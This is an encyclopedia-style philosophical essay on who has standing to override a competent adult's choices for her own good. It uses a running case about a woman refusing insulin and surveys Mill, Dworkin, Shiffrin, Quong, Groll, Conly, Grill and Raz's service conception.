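# Standing to make paternalistic decisions about others

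## What paternalism is and what standing to intervene means

Paternalism means interfering with or steering a person's choices without their consent and for their own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is paternalistic if lawmakers intend it to protect the riders. So is a doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare the patient distress. The word derives from the Latin for father. According to Grill's *Paternalism* (2012), writers began using it in the late nineteenth century, mostly to describe benevolence within a hierarchy, such as a factory owner's towards his workers. Moral philosophers have since dropped hierarchy from its meaning.

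Most of the debate about paternalism concerns when it is justified and what is wrong with it when it is not. Far fewer writers ask who may act paternalistically. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, found this neglect surprising even in work on epistemic paternalism, which concerns interference in other people's inquiries. An agent's standing to intervene is whatever entitles that agent in particular to override or steer someone else, as distinct from the good the intervention would do.

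Ana, a competent adult with diabetes, refuses insulin. She knows what it does and how ill she will become without it, but she has had enough of the treatment. Her sister, a nurse, a stranger, a public official and a care robot could each override her refusal. Suppose that each would do so by giving her a dose while she sleeps, that each has an innocent reason to be in the house, and that the dose would do her the same good whoever gave it. Overriding her may still seem more acceptable from some of them than from others, but it is hard to say what makes the difference.

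### Two definitions

Gerald Dworkin, from whose definition many later writers start, sets out three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. The labels below are those that van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, gives them. An intervener X acts paternalistically towards a target Y by doing, or omitting to do, Z when:

- *Interference:* Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
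- *No consent:* X acts without Y's consent.
- *Improvement:* X acts only because X believes that Z will make Y better off, keep Y from becoming worse off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

A secret injection meets all three conditions if the person giving it is acting for Ana's welfare. It is harder to tell whether gentler acts meet the interference condition. Dworkin gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills because she fears her husband may kill himself. The pills are hers, so it is unclear whether she limits his liberty at all. A similar doubt would arise if Ana's sister locked away the sweets in her own kitchen before Ana came to stay.

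The consent condition requires only that the intervener act without the target's consent. The target need not have refused, and may not even know about the intervention. People can also consent in advance, as Grill points out, by appointing a guardian to look after their interests once they are incapacitated. If that consent is valid, the guardian who later interferes does not act paternalistically. If Ana had given her sister this power and had since lost the ability to decide, the injection might not count as paternalistic.

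Under the improvement condition, whether an act is paternalistic depends on its motive. An official who orders the dose only to keep a hospital bed free does not act paternalistically, even though Ana gets the same injection. Cases with mixed motives are less clear, and Dworkin himself asks whether "only because" is too strict. The current wording requires only that the intervener believe the act will benefit Ana, so a nurse who misjudges the dose and harms her has still acted paternalistically. Croce, however, reads Dworkin as requiring an actual benefit. The condition also presupposes an intervener with beliefs and motives, which a care robot may not have.

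Other critics think the boundary lies in the wrong place. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, finds Dworkin's shorter definition, interference with people against their will, both too narrow and too broad. A parent who offers a child dessert for finishing their vegetables treats the child paternalistically, even though the child welcomes the offer and the parent doesn't interfere. The definition also wrongly covers someone who improves your life against your will purely to win a bet.

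Ryan (2015), in *Paternalism*, goes further and drops the interference condition. On his analysis, the paternalist acts without regard to what she believes the target wants, and she does so because she has a "positive epistemic standing" in favour of thinking that the target will or might benefit. Epistemic standing here means grounds for a belief, not entitlement to intervene. The grounds can be weak, since in *Libertarian paternalism is hard paternalism*, Ryan (2018) writes that the intervener "need only suspect" that the act may help.

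The two definitions disagree if Ana's sister, without asking, buys a month's insulin and leaves it in Ana's fridge. Ana can ignore it, so Dworkin's interference condition seems unmet. Ryan can call the act paternalistic and add, as he does of similar acts, that it may be permissible. The definitions also disagree about a nurse who would inject Ana regardless of what Ana wanted, when Ana has told someone else that she agrees to the injection. Her consent rules out paternalism under Dworkin's conditions, but the nurse's indifference to her wishes appears to be enough under Ryan's. Ryan's definition suits an inquiry into standing rather well, because people resent unwelcome steering by the wrong person even when it leaves all their options open. Its drawback is that "paternalistic" no longer implies that anyone has lost any freedom.

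### Soft and hard paternalism, and capacity

Much depends on whether Ana's refusal expresses what she wants. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) imagines a person about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for a warning. Mill argues that someone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is risky but not certain to fail, Mill allows others to warn him but not to stop him, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, for the delirious, and for anyone too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

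In Dworkin's version of the story, the walker speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge and, if he does, would let him go on, even to his death. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Soft paternalism stops a choice that is uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides a voluntary one. If Ana had refused because she wrongly thought the vial was contaminated, an intervener could claim to be serving her real wishes. But she knows the facts, so anyone who injects her is practising hard paternalism. Mill's reasoning about the bridge does not apply to her, because it depends on the walker not wanting what is about to happen to him.

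An intervention can be gentle and still count as hard paternalism. Employers who enrol their staff in a pension plan by default, with an easy way out, coerce nobody, and advocates of such "libertarian paternalism" stress that it leaves every choice available. Ryan nevertheless classes it as hard paternalism. Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If Ana wants to live a long life and believes that herbal tea will control her blood sugar, a weak paternalist may intervene, because her method will defeat her aim. If she values freedom from treatment above a longer life, only a strong paternalist, who is willing to correct people's ends, has any case for giving her the injection.

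Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice. It is specific to a decision and a time. Ana may be able to decide about insulin this evening but not in two days, when untreated diabetes has left her confused. She can have capacity even if everyone around her thinks her refusal is foolish. A person with full capacity may still choose involuntarily because she is misinformed or under threat, and soft paternalism can then apply to her.

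Capacity determines who bears the burden of proof. Dworkin attributes to Mill the view that the objector must make the case against paternalism toward a child, while the paternalist must make the case for it toward an adult of sound mind. Whether the paternalist can ever do so is disputed. Van Oosterum adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson in which Tom, who is neither mentally ill nor incompetent, wants to kill himself over a passing disappointment, perhaps because someone else adopted the rabbit he wanted from an animal shelter. Tom knows he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks stopping him is justified, but concedes that a staunch anti-paternalist would disagree. The example is of limited help with Ana's case, because much of its force comes from the triviality of Tom's reason and his own expectation that he will change his mind, whereas Ana's refusal may be settled.

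### Whether to intervene, and whose intervention it is

Ana's capacity is the same whoever holds the syringe, so it can't explain a difference in standing between her sister and a stranger. Schroeder makes the same point about children. If something about being a child justified paternalism, it would justify paternalism by anyone, including strangers and other children, yet parents plainly may do things to their children that strangers may not. Philosophers who start from the child's condition therefore need something else to explain the difference. They might say that anyone's intervention would be justified in principle but only some people have the standing to carry it out, or that a social convention gives the job to a few guardians, who can delegate part of it to, say, a swimming coach. Schroeder doubts that delegation explains enough, because grandparents offer children incentives that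 the parents never approved. He bases his account on the relationship instead, and argues that objectionable paternalism is treating people as if you were their parent when you are not.

We can ask whether giving Ana insulin would be justified, considering what it would do for her and to her, and also whether this particular agent has standing to give it. Even if those effects favour giving the dose, the nurse might have standing to give it when a stranger does not. Ana's sister might have standing to step in and still be wrong to do so, because the treatment would gain Ana very little. On Schroeder's view the two answers are connected, since the agent's relationship with Ana helps to settle whether the act is permissible at all, but asking both questions doesn't require assuming that their answers are independent.

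Cases involving adults are a cleaner test than cases involving children. In *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, Munch and Midtgaard (2026) describe Marc, who watches a person drink heavily in a park. When the drinker drops a bottle opener, Marc quietly moves it out of sight for the drinker's own good. In the companion case, Marc hides the opener from his partner, Sarah, who drinks too much. The benefit and the interference are the same in both cases, yet hiding the opener from Sarah seems less troubling. A model that weighs only the target's autonomy against the target's well-being appears to imply the same verdict on both. Munch and Midtgaard treat the difference as something to be explained, and they eventually argue that such a model can accommodate it. Their evidence is an intuition about two invented cases, and they grant that closeness does not always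 make paternalism less objectionable. Still, anyone who thinks that only the amounts of benefit and interference matter has to explain the intuition away.

### Three things that standing can mean

Saying that someone has standing to override Ana may mean that they have permission, authority, or a stronger reason to act than other people do.

An agent with permission does no wrong by acting. Duncan (2025) observes in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that friends may offer advice and hard truths that would be out of place from an acquaintance. Munch and Midtgaard note that you may brush dandruff off your partner's jacket but not off a stranger's. Permissions also vary in how much they allow, so the nurse may be free to argue with Ana but not to inject her.

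Authority is a power to decide what someone else must do. If the official had authority over Ana's treatment, Ana would be obligated to accept it and would be at fault for resisting. Permission alone would not create that obligation, so she could push the needle away without wronging anyone.

Having a stronger reason to intervene is also different from having standing to do so. Ana's sister may have more reason than a stranger to do something about the refusal, and it may count against her if she does nothing. That alone does not entitle her to use a syringe, just as a mother's excellent reasons for wanting to stop her grown son's marriage do not entitle her to stop it. Being Ana's sister also does not settle how strong her reason is. Duncan suspects that being someone's sibling, unlike being their friend, spouse or parent, may bring no particular duties. Siblings often become friends, and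 then the norms of friendship apply to them.

A person can have authority over someone without having a special reason to care for them, as an official may, or have such a reason without authority, as a devoted sister may. In Mill's bridge example, a passer-by needs neither. Mill allows "either a public officer or any one else" to stop the walker because the danger is certain, the walker does not know of it and there is no time to warn him. Disputes about standing become serious as fewer of these conditions hold, and in Ana's case the person at risk is fully aware of the danger.

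Standing to intervene is different from moral status, which means being owed moral consideration for one's own sake. The two are easily confused because philosophers often call moral status "moral standing". A newborn has moral status but no standing to make decisions for anyone else. A public health agency may have authority over patients even though nobody owes the agency anything for its own sake. Whether a care robot is owed moral consideration is therefore a separate question from whether it may override Ana.

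### Kinds of reason

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The fact that insulin would keep Ana well is a pro tanto reason to give it to her, and her refusal is a reason not to. On what van Oosterum calls the mainstream view, there is always some reason to avoid paternalism, even when it is right on balance. According to some theories of what is wrong with paternalism, her refusal excludes her welfare from consideration altogether, rather than being weighed against it.

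Reasons also differ in who has them. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone. Ana's illness would be bad for her, and that gives the stranger, the official and the nurse alike a reason to respond. An agent-relative reason is one that a particular agent has, and another lacks, because of who they are. For example, the nurse has a duty to her patient, and the sister has whatever reasons come from her years with Ana.

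Facts about who the intervener is can strengthen the case for acting, as when Marc owes Sarah more care than he owes a drinker in the park, or they can weaken the target's complaint about being overridden. Munch and Midtgaard set the extra duty of care aside and argue that Sarah would have less to complain about even without it. A person may therefore have a strong agent-relative reason to intervene without the target's complaint being any weaker.

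If all the reasons in Ana's case were agent-neutral, it would matter who gave her the insulin only because some agents would do it better, for example by knowing the dose more surely or damaging her trust less. A robot that dosed more accurately than the nurse, and was otherwise no worse, would then have the better claim. If some of the reasons or permissions are agent-relative, the robot could outperform the other four and still lack a reason or permission that the nurse or the sister has.

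## The person's own authority over their life

Anyone who wants to give Ana the insulin must first address her claim that the decision is hers. If she has authority over her own treatment, the nurse's skill and the sister's devotion may not give them standing to decide for her. Philosophers mostly agree that a competent adult's refusal counts for a great deal, but their explanations of why differ and do not all bar the same people from overriding it.

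### Sovereignty over oneself

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that others may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to someone else. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," because the individual is sovereign over "his own body and mind." This principle protects Ana, though Mill does not extend it to children or the peoples he calls barbarians.

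On this principle nobody may inject her, and the nurse has no more standing to do so than the stranger. Anyone may talk to her, though. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, points out that Mill objects to compulsion and control but permits remonstrating, reasoning, persuading and entreating.

The strength of the prohibition depends on the argument for it. Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. If interference is wrong because it usually makes people worse off, there is only a presumption against it, and an intervener could try to show that Ana's case is an exception. The argument from free choice is harder to overcome, though Dworkin thinks even this one allows some paternalism.

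Mill's principle also needs a way to pick out the choices that concern only the chooser. Ana's sister will grieve if she dies, and a hospital may have to treat her if she collapses. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, notes the worry that almost no action concerns the agent alone. Joel Feinberg, who defended a strict version of Mill's view in *Harm to Self* (1986), tried to meet this worry by drawing the boundary at direct violations of other people's interests. He argued that a person's life belongs to that person, so any choice within that boundary must be theirs to make. A sister's grief is probably not such a violation.

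Feinberg protects only choices that are "voluntary enough," and he raises the standard as the risk grows and the harm becomes harder to reverse. Ana's refusal could kill her, so it would have to meet a high standard. Once it did, her own good could no longer support a law that let an official force insulin on her. Feinberg was writing for legislators, however. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, observes that Feinberg does not commit himself on whether a private individual may count someone's own good as a reason when deciding how to treat that person, so his argument leaves open whether Ana's sister may do so.

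### Substituting one's own judgement

Seana Shiffrin is less concerned with lost liberty than with whose judgement prevails. On her definition, which Groll quotes, A's conduct towards B is paternalistic when it:

- aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on B or on B's sphere of legitimate agency;
- substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's;
- is directed at B's own interests, or at matters that legitimately lie within B's control; and
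- rests on A's view that A's judgement or agency in the matter is, or is likely to be, superior to B's.

Shiffrin's definition of paternalism does not require concern for the other person's welfare. Suppose the nurse takes over Ana's insulin records because she can't bear to see them kept badly. She is not trying to benefit Ana, so Dworkin's definition does not cover her action, but Shiffrin's does.

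Under Shiffrin's last condition, an act is paternalistic partly because the person acting is confident that their own judgement is better, so that confidence can hardly excuse the act. *Identity Threat* applies Shiffrin's idea to Tina, who thinks her friend Ursula is bad at choosing where to study and steers her choice. Ursula may admit that Tina knows more about education, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide her. She has grounds for resentment even if Tina's advice would have been excellent. Ana could make the same complaint to the nurse. She would have no such complaint if she had asked the nurse to take charge of her doses, because she would then be exercising her own judgement by relying on the nurse's.

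It is hard to say what is legitimately within someone's control, and Shiffrin accepts that a full account would need a theory of people's rights over their own affairs. An injection into Ana's body is an easy case, but Groll offers a harder one. Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing if she goes to loud concerts without earplugs, but she plans to go to another. She can get there only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. The keys are his, so he seems to take nothing from Fatima that she had a right to.

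Groll argues that each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for their own good, and that anyone else needs authorisation to do so. Ana's sister, who locked away the sweets in her own kitchen before Ana's visit, infringed this right if she did so overridingly for Ana's sake and without caring whether Ana would welcome it.

The proposal makes generosity look suspicious. Groll answers that people who give presents or throw surprise parties can usually presume permission. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, finds this answer unsatisfactory. In her example, Amy buys a book for a colleague, Sam, knowing that he likes to read. Sam has never waived any right against such kindness, and working with Amy hardly counts as waiving it, yet she owes him no apology. But if Sam has said that he does not want a book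 and Amy buys one to cure him of his dislike of reading, she does wrong him. Sheintul thinks this is because Amy has taken over a decision that was Sam's to make. She doubts that acting for his good is the problem, and she doesn't commit herself on whether people actually have a right against having their decisions taken over in this way.

Sheintul's version fits Ana's case better. A stranger who leaves insulin on Ana's doorstep doesn't take over any of Ana's decisions, unless she has asked people to stop. Someone who injects her in her sleep takes over a decision about her body and health, which Sheintul counts among the matters a person legitimately controls.

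### The negative judgement, and who makes it

Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because the intervener acts on a negative judgement of the target's ability to advance her own interests. This treats the target as if she could not make effective decisions about her own good and, in Quong's view, diminishes her status as a free and equal citizen, even when the intervention only adds to her options. He accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong.

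Quong does distinguish between interveners. The political philosopher Steven Wall compared a friend who offers someone $50 to visit a nature park with a state that subsidises visits, and found the subsidy no more objectionable. Quong replies that the friend is more likely to be justified, because a friend acts on detailed knowledge of one person, while the state treats all its citizens as though they needed to be paid to appreciate nature. By this reasoning, Ana's sister is more likely to be justified than the official.

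A negative judgement may not wrong anybody. The nurse may have good evidence that Ana is making a mistake, and it seems odd that a well-supported belief could wrong her because of its content. Everyone makes mistakes about their own interests, so saying that Ana has made one doesn't place her below other people. People's equal moral status also doesn't depend on their being equally good at choosing. Quong's worry is more plausible as a claim about social status, meaning how others regard a person and how she comes to regard herself. Neighbours who learn that Ana has to have her medicine managed may start to look down on her. That would harm her, but whether it happens depends on the neighbours. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, likewise denies that paternalism carries a distinctive insult and treats it as one form of a more general failure of respect.

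There is also a good case that the state has better standing to intervene than a friend. As an institution, it has no personal life to manage, so it cannot think it manages its own life better than Ana manages hers. A general law also doesn't single her out. Legislators who tax sugary drinks believe that some people will drink too much, without having any view about Ana, whereas a friend who offers her money to give them up has clearly formed one. The friend's detailed knowledge can make the intervention more offensive. A woman who puts free park tickets through random letterboxes because she thinks people neglect nature is merely eccentric. If she writes to acquaintances she has noticed neglecting it, they will probably be offended, even though she is better informed about them. Mutual understanding sometimes makes a friend's intervention acceptable, but it also makes it more hurtful to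 learn that a friend thinks you incompetent.

This advantage disappears if the people who govern hold their citizens in contempt, or if citizens have good reason to suspect it. It also applies only to general rules. An official who orders a dose for Ana by name loses it, because he has assessed her in particular and decided that her judgement is poor. A care robot that selects her for treatment does not act at a distance either, even if it has no habits of its own to compare with hers.

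### Treating a refusal as settling the matter

Sovereignty and legitimate control both suggest that Ana can make demands that others must heed. Stephen Darwall develops this thought in his work on second-personal reasons, which depend on one person's authority to make a demand of another. He argues, against Joseph Raz, that this authority cannot be explained in terms of something more basic. On this view, people who override Ana for her own good fail to recognise her authority to refuse, even if they feel kindly towards her and judge her interests accurately.

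*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) draws on Darwall and Raz to explain what recognising that authority involves. In its examples, Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube placed in his stomach to survive. He understands the procedure but refuses it because he thinks it is not worth the risk. Carl needs the same operation and also refuses, but he is confused, has a poor grasp of the risks and believes his doctor is conspiring against him. He has never been competent, so there are no earlier instructions to follow.

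Suppose that Bob and Carl both go without the operation because they do not want it. Groll thinks their refusals matter in different ways. Carl's surrogate has to ask what would be good for Carl. Forcing surgery on him might be traumatic, and having some control over his life may be part of what makes it go well. If these considerations outweigh everything else, Carl's will is "substantially decisive." Bob's will should be "structurally decisive." His refusal is like an order that only he is authorised to give, and it excludes questions about his good from the doctor's deliberation.

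A doctor can therefore do what Bob wants and still disrespect him. Groll imagines a doctor who tells Bob that she has weighed everything and decided against surgery because he does not want it. Bob could fairly object that the decision was not hers to make. Ana's sister would make the same mistake if she put the syringe away only because she thought a forced injection would upset Ana too much. On Groll's definition, anyone who acts for another person's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive acts paternalistically, whatever the outcome.

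Groll contrasts this practical authority with authority about what is true. An expert's claim gives you no reason to believe it if you know it is false, but Bob's demand can give you reason to comply even if you know it will do no good. The nurse has an expert's authority about insulin, so her authority doesn't compete with Ana's authority over whether anyone injects her.

While Ana is competent, nobody may decide for her. An intervener also cannot wait two days until she is confused and then override her, because Groll holds that a surrogate remains bound by what a patient demanded while competent, though he sets aside the hard cases in which a person's mind has since declined greatly. Someone in Carl's position needs a decision-maker, who acts paternalistically but without disrespect. Groll does not explain why one person rather than another should fill this role. Ana's refusal also does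 not entitle her to whatever treatment she likes, and the nurse may decline to provide something for reasons unrelated to Ana's good.

Groll is less sure what makes some paternalism impermissible. He tests the obvious answer, that the target has a right to decide, against the cases of two company owners. Eleanor bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban for the same reason, but after her employees petition for it. Neither believes she needs permission, yet only Eleanor seems to do wrong. Groll's preferred explanation is that Eleanor sets aside her employees' wishes partly because she thinks they are failing to use their capacity for sound judgement. Zella has no such belief, and neither does Carl's surrogate, since Carl lacks that capacity.

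Groll admits that this explanation doesn't cover cases where people really are about to judge badly and the intervener has good evidence of it. He says it is "a hard question" why stepping in should still be wrong in these cases, and he leaves it for another occasion.

### The case for letting benefit decide

Sarah Conly argues that in many cases it isn't wrong to override people's choices for their own good. *Against Autonomy* (2013) says that respect for autonomy assumes people are good judges of how to reach their own goals, and that psychology and behavioural economics have shown this assumption to be false. People who want long lives smoke and overeat, and people who want a secure old age fail to save. Warnings and incentives have not worked well enough. When she wrote, about a fifth of American adults still smoked, though she thought most of them probably wished they didn't. She would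 ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, raise compulsory savings and limit personal debt.

Conly's central example is a man about to drink antifreeze that he has mistaken for a sports drink. She would pull his arm away if he did not believe the warning, and she thinks anyone who let him drink out of respect for his decision would be cruel. She argues that no difference in principle separates this case from many others. Philosophers have tried to confine paternalism to choices that are involuntary or uninformed, or to harms that are immediate and severe, but each of these properties comes in degrees. A motorcyclist who knows the accident figures but has never vividly imagined a head injury is only partly informed, and Conly thinks most of us are in that condition most of the time. The only test she accepts is whether an intervention does people more good than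 harm, including psychological and social harm.

In her précis of the book, also called *Against autonomy*, Conly argues that common views about when to intervene are inconsistent. Others would stop her from doing something that would ruin another person's future, but most people think they should let her ruin her own, even if she will bitterly regret it.

Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, reaches a related conclusion without relying on human error, since he assumes that people are right about what is good for them. He gives four arguments against the doctrine, which he finds in Feinberg, that a person's good is an invalid reason for interfering with her sufficiently voluntary choices. An invalid reason is excluded from consideration rather than outweighed, so it cannot settle the matter even when the other reasons are evenly balanced.

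Grill begins with a variation on Mill's bridge. A calm, intelligent and well-informed walker has miscalculated the risk of crossing a bridge. We have studied it more thoroughly and know that it will probably collapse. Her choice is highly voluntary, so the doctrine apparently requires us to let her fall. Feinberg can raise the standard of voluntariness because the danger is so great, but Grill objects that this gives too much weight to how voluntary a choice is and too little to the value of the liberty at stake. He finds it absurd that Feinberg would demand less voluntariness of five people playing a round of Russian roulette than of someone carefully planning suicide, because the roulette is far less likely to kill.

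Grill's next case involves a fully voluntary choice. A performer wants to attempt a stunt that carries some risk to her own health and a small risk to a passer-by. Suppose, for illustration, that respecting her liberty has a weight of 10, protecting the passer-by 8 and protecting her own health 3. The reasons to stop her add up to 11, and Grill concludes that we should stop her. If her health does not count, the total falls to 8 and we should let her go ahead. Yet she may agree with us entirely about how much her own health matters and disagree only about the passer-by.

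Young teenagers pose another problem for the doctrine. Liberty matters to a thirteen-year-old too, and adults weigh it against her welfare when they decide whether to stop her. Grill asks why, if this weighing adequately respects her liberty, an adult's liberty needs the extra protection of treating the adult's welfare as irrelevant.

The last argument is about thresholds. If one person attempting suicide is just below the required degree of voluntariness and another is just above it, stopping the first may be overwhelmingly justified and stopping the second overwhelmingly unjustified, although they differ by only one small piece of information. Grill advises anti-paternalists to let a person's good count for gradually less as her choice becomes more voluntary. This would remove the sudden jump, but he thinks the other three objections would remain.

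If Grill is right, the good that insulin would do Ana counts as a reason to intervene, however competent she is. If we also accept Conly's test, an intervention is acceptable whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Whether the person intervening has standing would then make little independent difference.

### Replies

Conly's examples are more persuasive for some refusals than for others. The man with the antifreeze wants to quench his thirst, and the regretful smoker wants to live longer than smoking will allow, so their choices work against their own goals. Ana knows the facts and has had enough of treatment. If being free of it matters more to her than a longer life, refusing it serves her goal. Conly could question whether Ana really understands what dying of untreated diabetes would be like, but if Conly would reject the refusal however well Ana understood this, she would be appealing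 to the intervener's values and no longer to an error on Ana's part.

Her charge of inconsistency also has an answer. A person who injures someone else overrides the victim's claim against being injured, but when Ana refuses insulin, the person who would have that claim is Ana herself. People also do not obviously lose authority over their own lives because their judgement is imperfect. Cholbi argues that respect for rational agents requires deference even when they reason with less than full competence. He accepts, however, that paternalism is a powerful but not decisive objection to an act. He thinks the force of the objection depends on both the act's benefit and how it engages the target's will. Correcting Ana's mistaken belief about how to stay alive would usually be less serious than replacing her view of what makes life worth living.

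Conly, too, decides who may intervene partly on grounds other than calculation. She prefers laws to having individuals "roam the planet interfering with each other's lives," partly because such individual interference would be inefficient. But she also insists on an elected government, arguing that weaknesses shared by everyone give no group the right to rule the rest. This argument would apply even to a self-appointed group that happened to make better decisions.

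Grill's arguments are more damaging, but to a narrower claim. They make it hard to maintain that a person's good never counts in favour of interfering with her, but they do not show that everyone may act on that reason. Ana's health can be a reason for someone to act without entitling the stranger to inject her, just as the mother's good reasons did not entitle her to stop her son's marriage. Grill would probably treat a person's authority over her own life as one more reason to be weighed, perhaps a very heavy one. His four cases are compatible with its weight varying with the intervener, and Munch and Midtgaard argued that a model of weighing could explain why Sarah has less to complain of than the drinker in the park.

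An absolute ban on paternalism is therefore hard to defend, but there is still a strong presumption against it. Benefit to the person does not by itself determine who could overcome that presumption, and the accounts differ greatly in what an intervener must do.

| Account | What an intervener needs | Consequence for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | A threat of harm to others; otherwise only persuasion | Anyone may argue with her; nobody may inject her |
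| Shiffrin | The target's authorisation, or a matter outside her legitimate control | Only someone she has authorised may take over |
| Quong | A benefit that outweighs the slight to her status; close knowledge of her helps | The sister has a better chance than the official |
| Defence of impersonal institutions | A general rule, made without contempt and aimed at nobody in particular | A law may insult her less than her sister would; an order naming her would not |
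| Darwall and Groll | Recognition that a competent refusal settles the matter | Nobody may decide for her while she is competent |
| Conly | Benefits greater than all the costs, normally through an elected government | A law could override her if she is mistaken about how to reach her own goals |
| Grill | Reasons, her own good among them, that outweigh her liberty | Her health always counts, but may not count enough |

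## Whether better judgement gives standing

The nurse knows more about diabetes than Ana does, and a well-made care robot might know more than the nurse. This seems to matter when they disagree with her about insulin. According to the argument from competence, whoever is more likely to choose well for Ana has standing to choose for her, provided the improvement is worth more than what she loses by not deciding herself.

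### A test of accuracy

The simplest version of the argument is a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the intervener picks the option that is better for the target, and *q* the chance that the target does. Let *S* be the stakes, meaning how much better the right option is than the wrong one, and *C* the cost to the target of being overridden. The intervener should step in if:

(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *C*

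Suppose Ana makes the right decision about her treatment 70 per cent of the time, and the nurse would make it 85 per cent of the time. The right decision gives Ana 100 more units of well-being than the wrong one, but being overridden lowers her well-being by 20. Letting the nurse decide gives an expected gain of 0.15 × 100, or 15 units, and so a net loss of 5. By this calculation, the nurse should leave the decision to Ana. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time should step in, because its expected gain is 25 units, a net gain of 5. If the right decision were worth 200 units instead, the nurse should step in too, for a net gain of 10.

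The test has some appeal. It gives weight to Ana's interest in deciding without letting that interest outweigh every other consideration, and it explains why people tolerate more interference when a life is in danger. It also protects people who choose well. If Ana were right 80 per cent of the time, even an infallible intervener would not be justified in overriding her at stakes of 100.

The result also depends on when Ana incurs a loss. If her mistakes and the nurse's are unrelated, they would disagree about 36 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and giving the nurse the final word would produce 15 more right answers, worth 1,500 units. If Ana loses 20 units only when the nurse overrules her, she loses 720 in total and the nurse passes. If she loses 20 whenever someone else has the final word, even when they agree, she loses 2,000 and the nurse fails. Groll would reject the whole calculation, but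 his view that a doctor can do what Bob wants and still disrespect him suggests the second way of counting.

Suppose that Ana's sister is exactly as accurate as the robot. Both score plus 5, so the test favours neither. If each acts on the result, Ana gets two doses of insulin, which is dangerous. We could add a rule that the most accurate candidate decides, but then the nurse would lose her standing if the hospital bought a more accurate machine. We could instead say that Ana loses 10 when her sister overrides her and 40 when a stranger does. That may well be right, but the difference then comes from the relationship and not from anyone's accuracy. The test compares the results of different people deciding, but it does not settle whose decision it is.

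### Accuracy about what

The test also needs a standard for what counts as a right decision. For questions about how to achieve a goal, such as whether herbal tea controls blood sugar, facts about the body provide that standard, so a nurse or a robot could have a measurable record of being right.

More medical knowledge would not, however, resolve a disagreement about acceptable risk. Suppose Ana wants to skip one dose so that she can enjoy a wedding. She and the nurse agree on the chance that she will end up in hospital and how bad that would be. The nurse thinks the evening isn't worth the risk and Ana thinks it is, but neither is wrong about the facts. Mill left the same kind of judgement to the walker at the risky bridge.

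If Ana values freedom from treatment above a longer life, the disagreement is about ends, and it is unclear what an accuracy of 0.95 would measure. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes two ways her evaluation might be mistaken. It might conflict with a standard internal to her outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or it might fail only by a standard wholly outside that outlook. An intervener who knows Ana well could be good at detecting the first kind of mistake. To claim that she has made the second kind, the intervener needs a theory of what is good for people that holds whether or not she accepts it.

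Even the internal standard is risky to apply. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) discusses patients with anorexia, who are often good at working out the consequences of their choices but give enormous priority to being thin. Some are ambivalent about this priority or hold it only for a time, so a doctor might say that it conflicts with their lasting values. Den Hartogh explores this reasoning without fully endorsing it. He warns that a doctor can easily start by applying the values a patient holds over time and end up applying the values she ought to hold.

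An intervener's advantage is therefore clearest in judging means and weakest in judging ends. Ana knows what insulin does, so a robot that predicts blood sugar perfectly is accurate about something she has not got wrong.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory that bases authority on what it does for the people subject to it. He was concerned, as Raz explains in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), with what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer is the service conception, on which an authority is legitimate because it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions:

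- *Normal justification:* the subject would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by being guided by the authority's directives than by not being guided by them.
- *Independence:* the matter is one on which it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.
- *Dependence:* the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

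Traffic law is the standard example. Drivers have reason to avoid collisions, and they avoid them more reliably if everyone obeys a legislator who tells them which side of the road to use. Raz calls this directive pre-emptive because it replaces some of the reasons drivers would otherwise have acted on, so they shouldn't weigh it against a preference for the other side.

The first condition resembles the accuracy test, since it compares how well the subject does with and without guidance. The independence condition limits where it applies. Raz thinks that people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they choose, so it is sometimes better to choose for oneself than to choose correctly. A matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom Ana marries. It is harder to say whether her medical treatment is more like marriage or traffic.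 The correct dose for someone who wants treatment looks like a technical question, but whether to continue treatment at all is much closer to a choice about what sort of life to have.

Meeting all three conditions would not by itself entitle the nurse to inject Ana in her sleep. Raz holds that people who use power over someone exercise authority only if they appeal to that person to comply, and the nurse makes no such appeal when she injects a sleeping woman. Her authority would give Ana a duty to take the insulin when told to, but the nurse would need a further argument for giving it by stealth.

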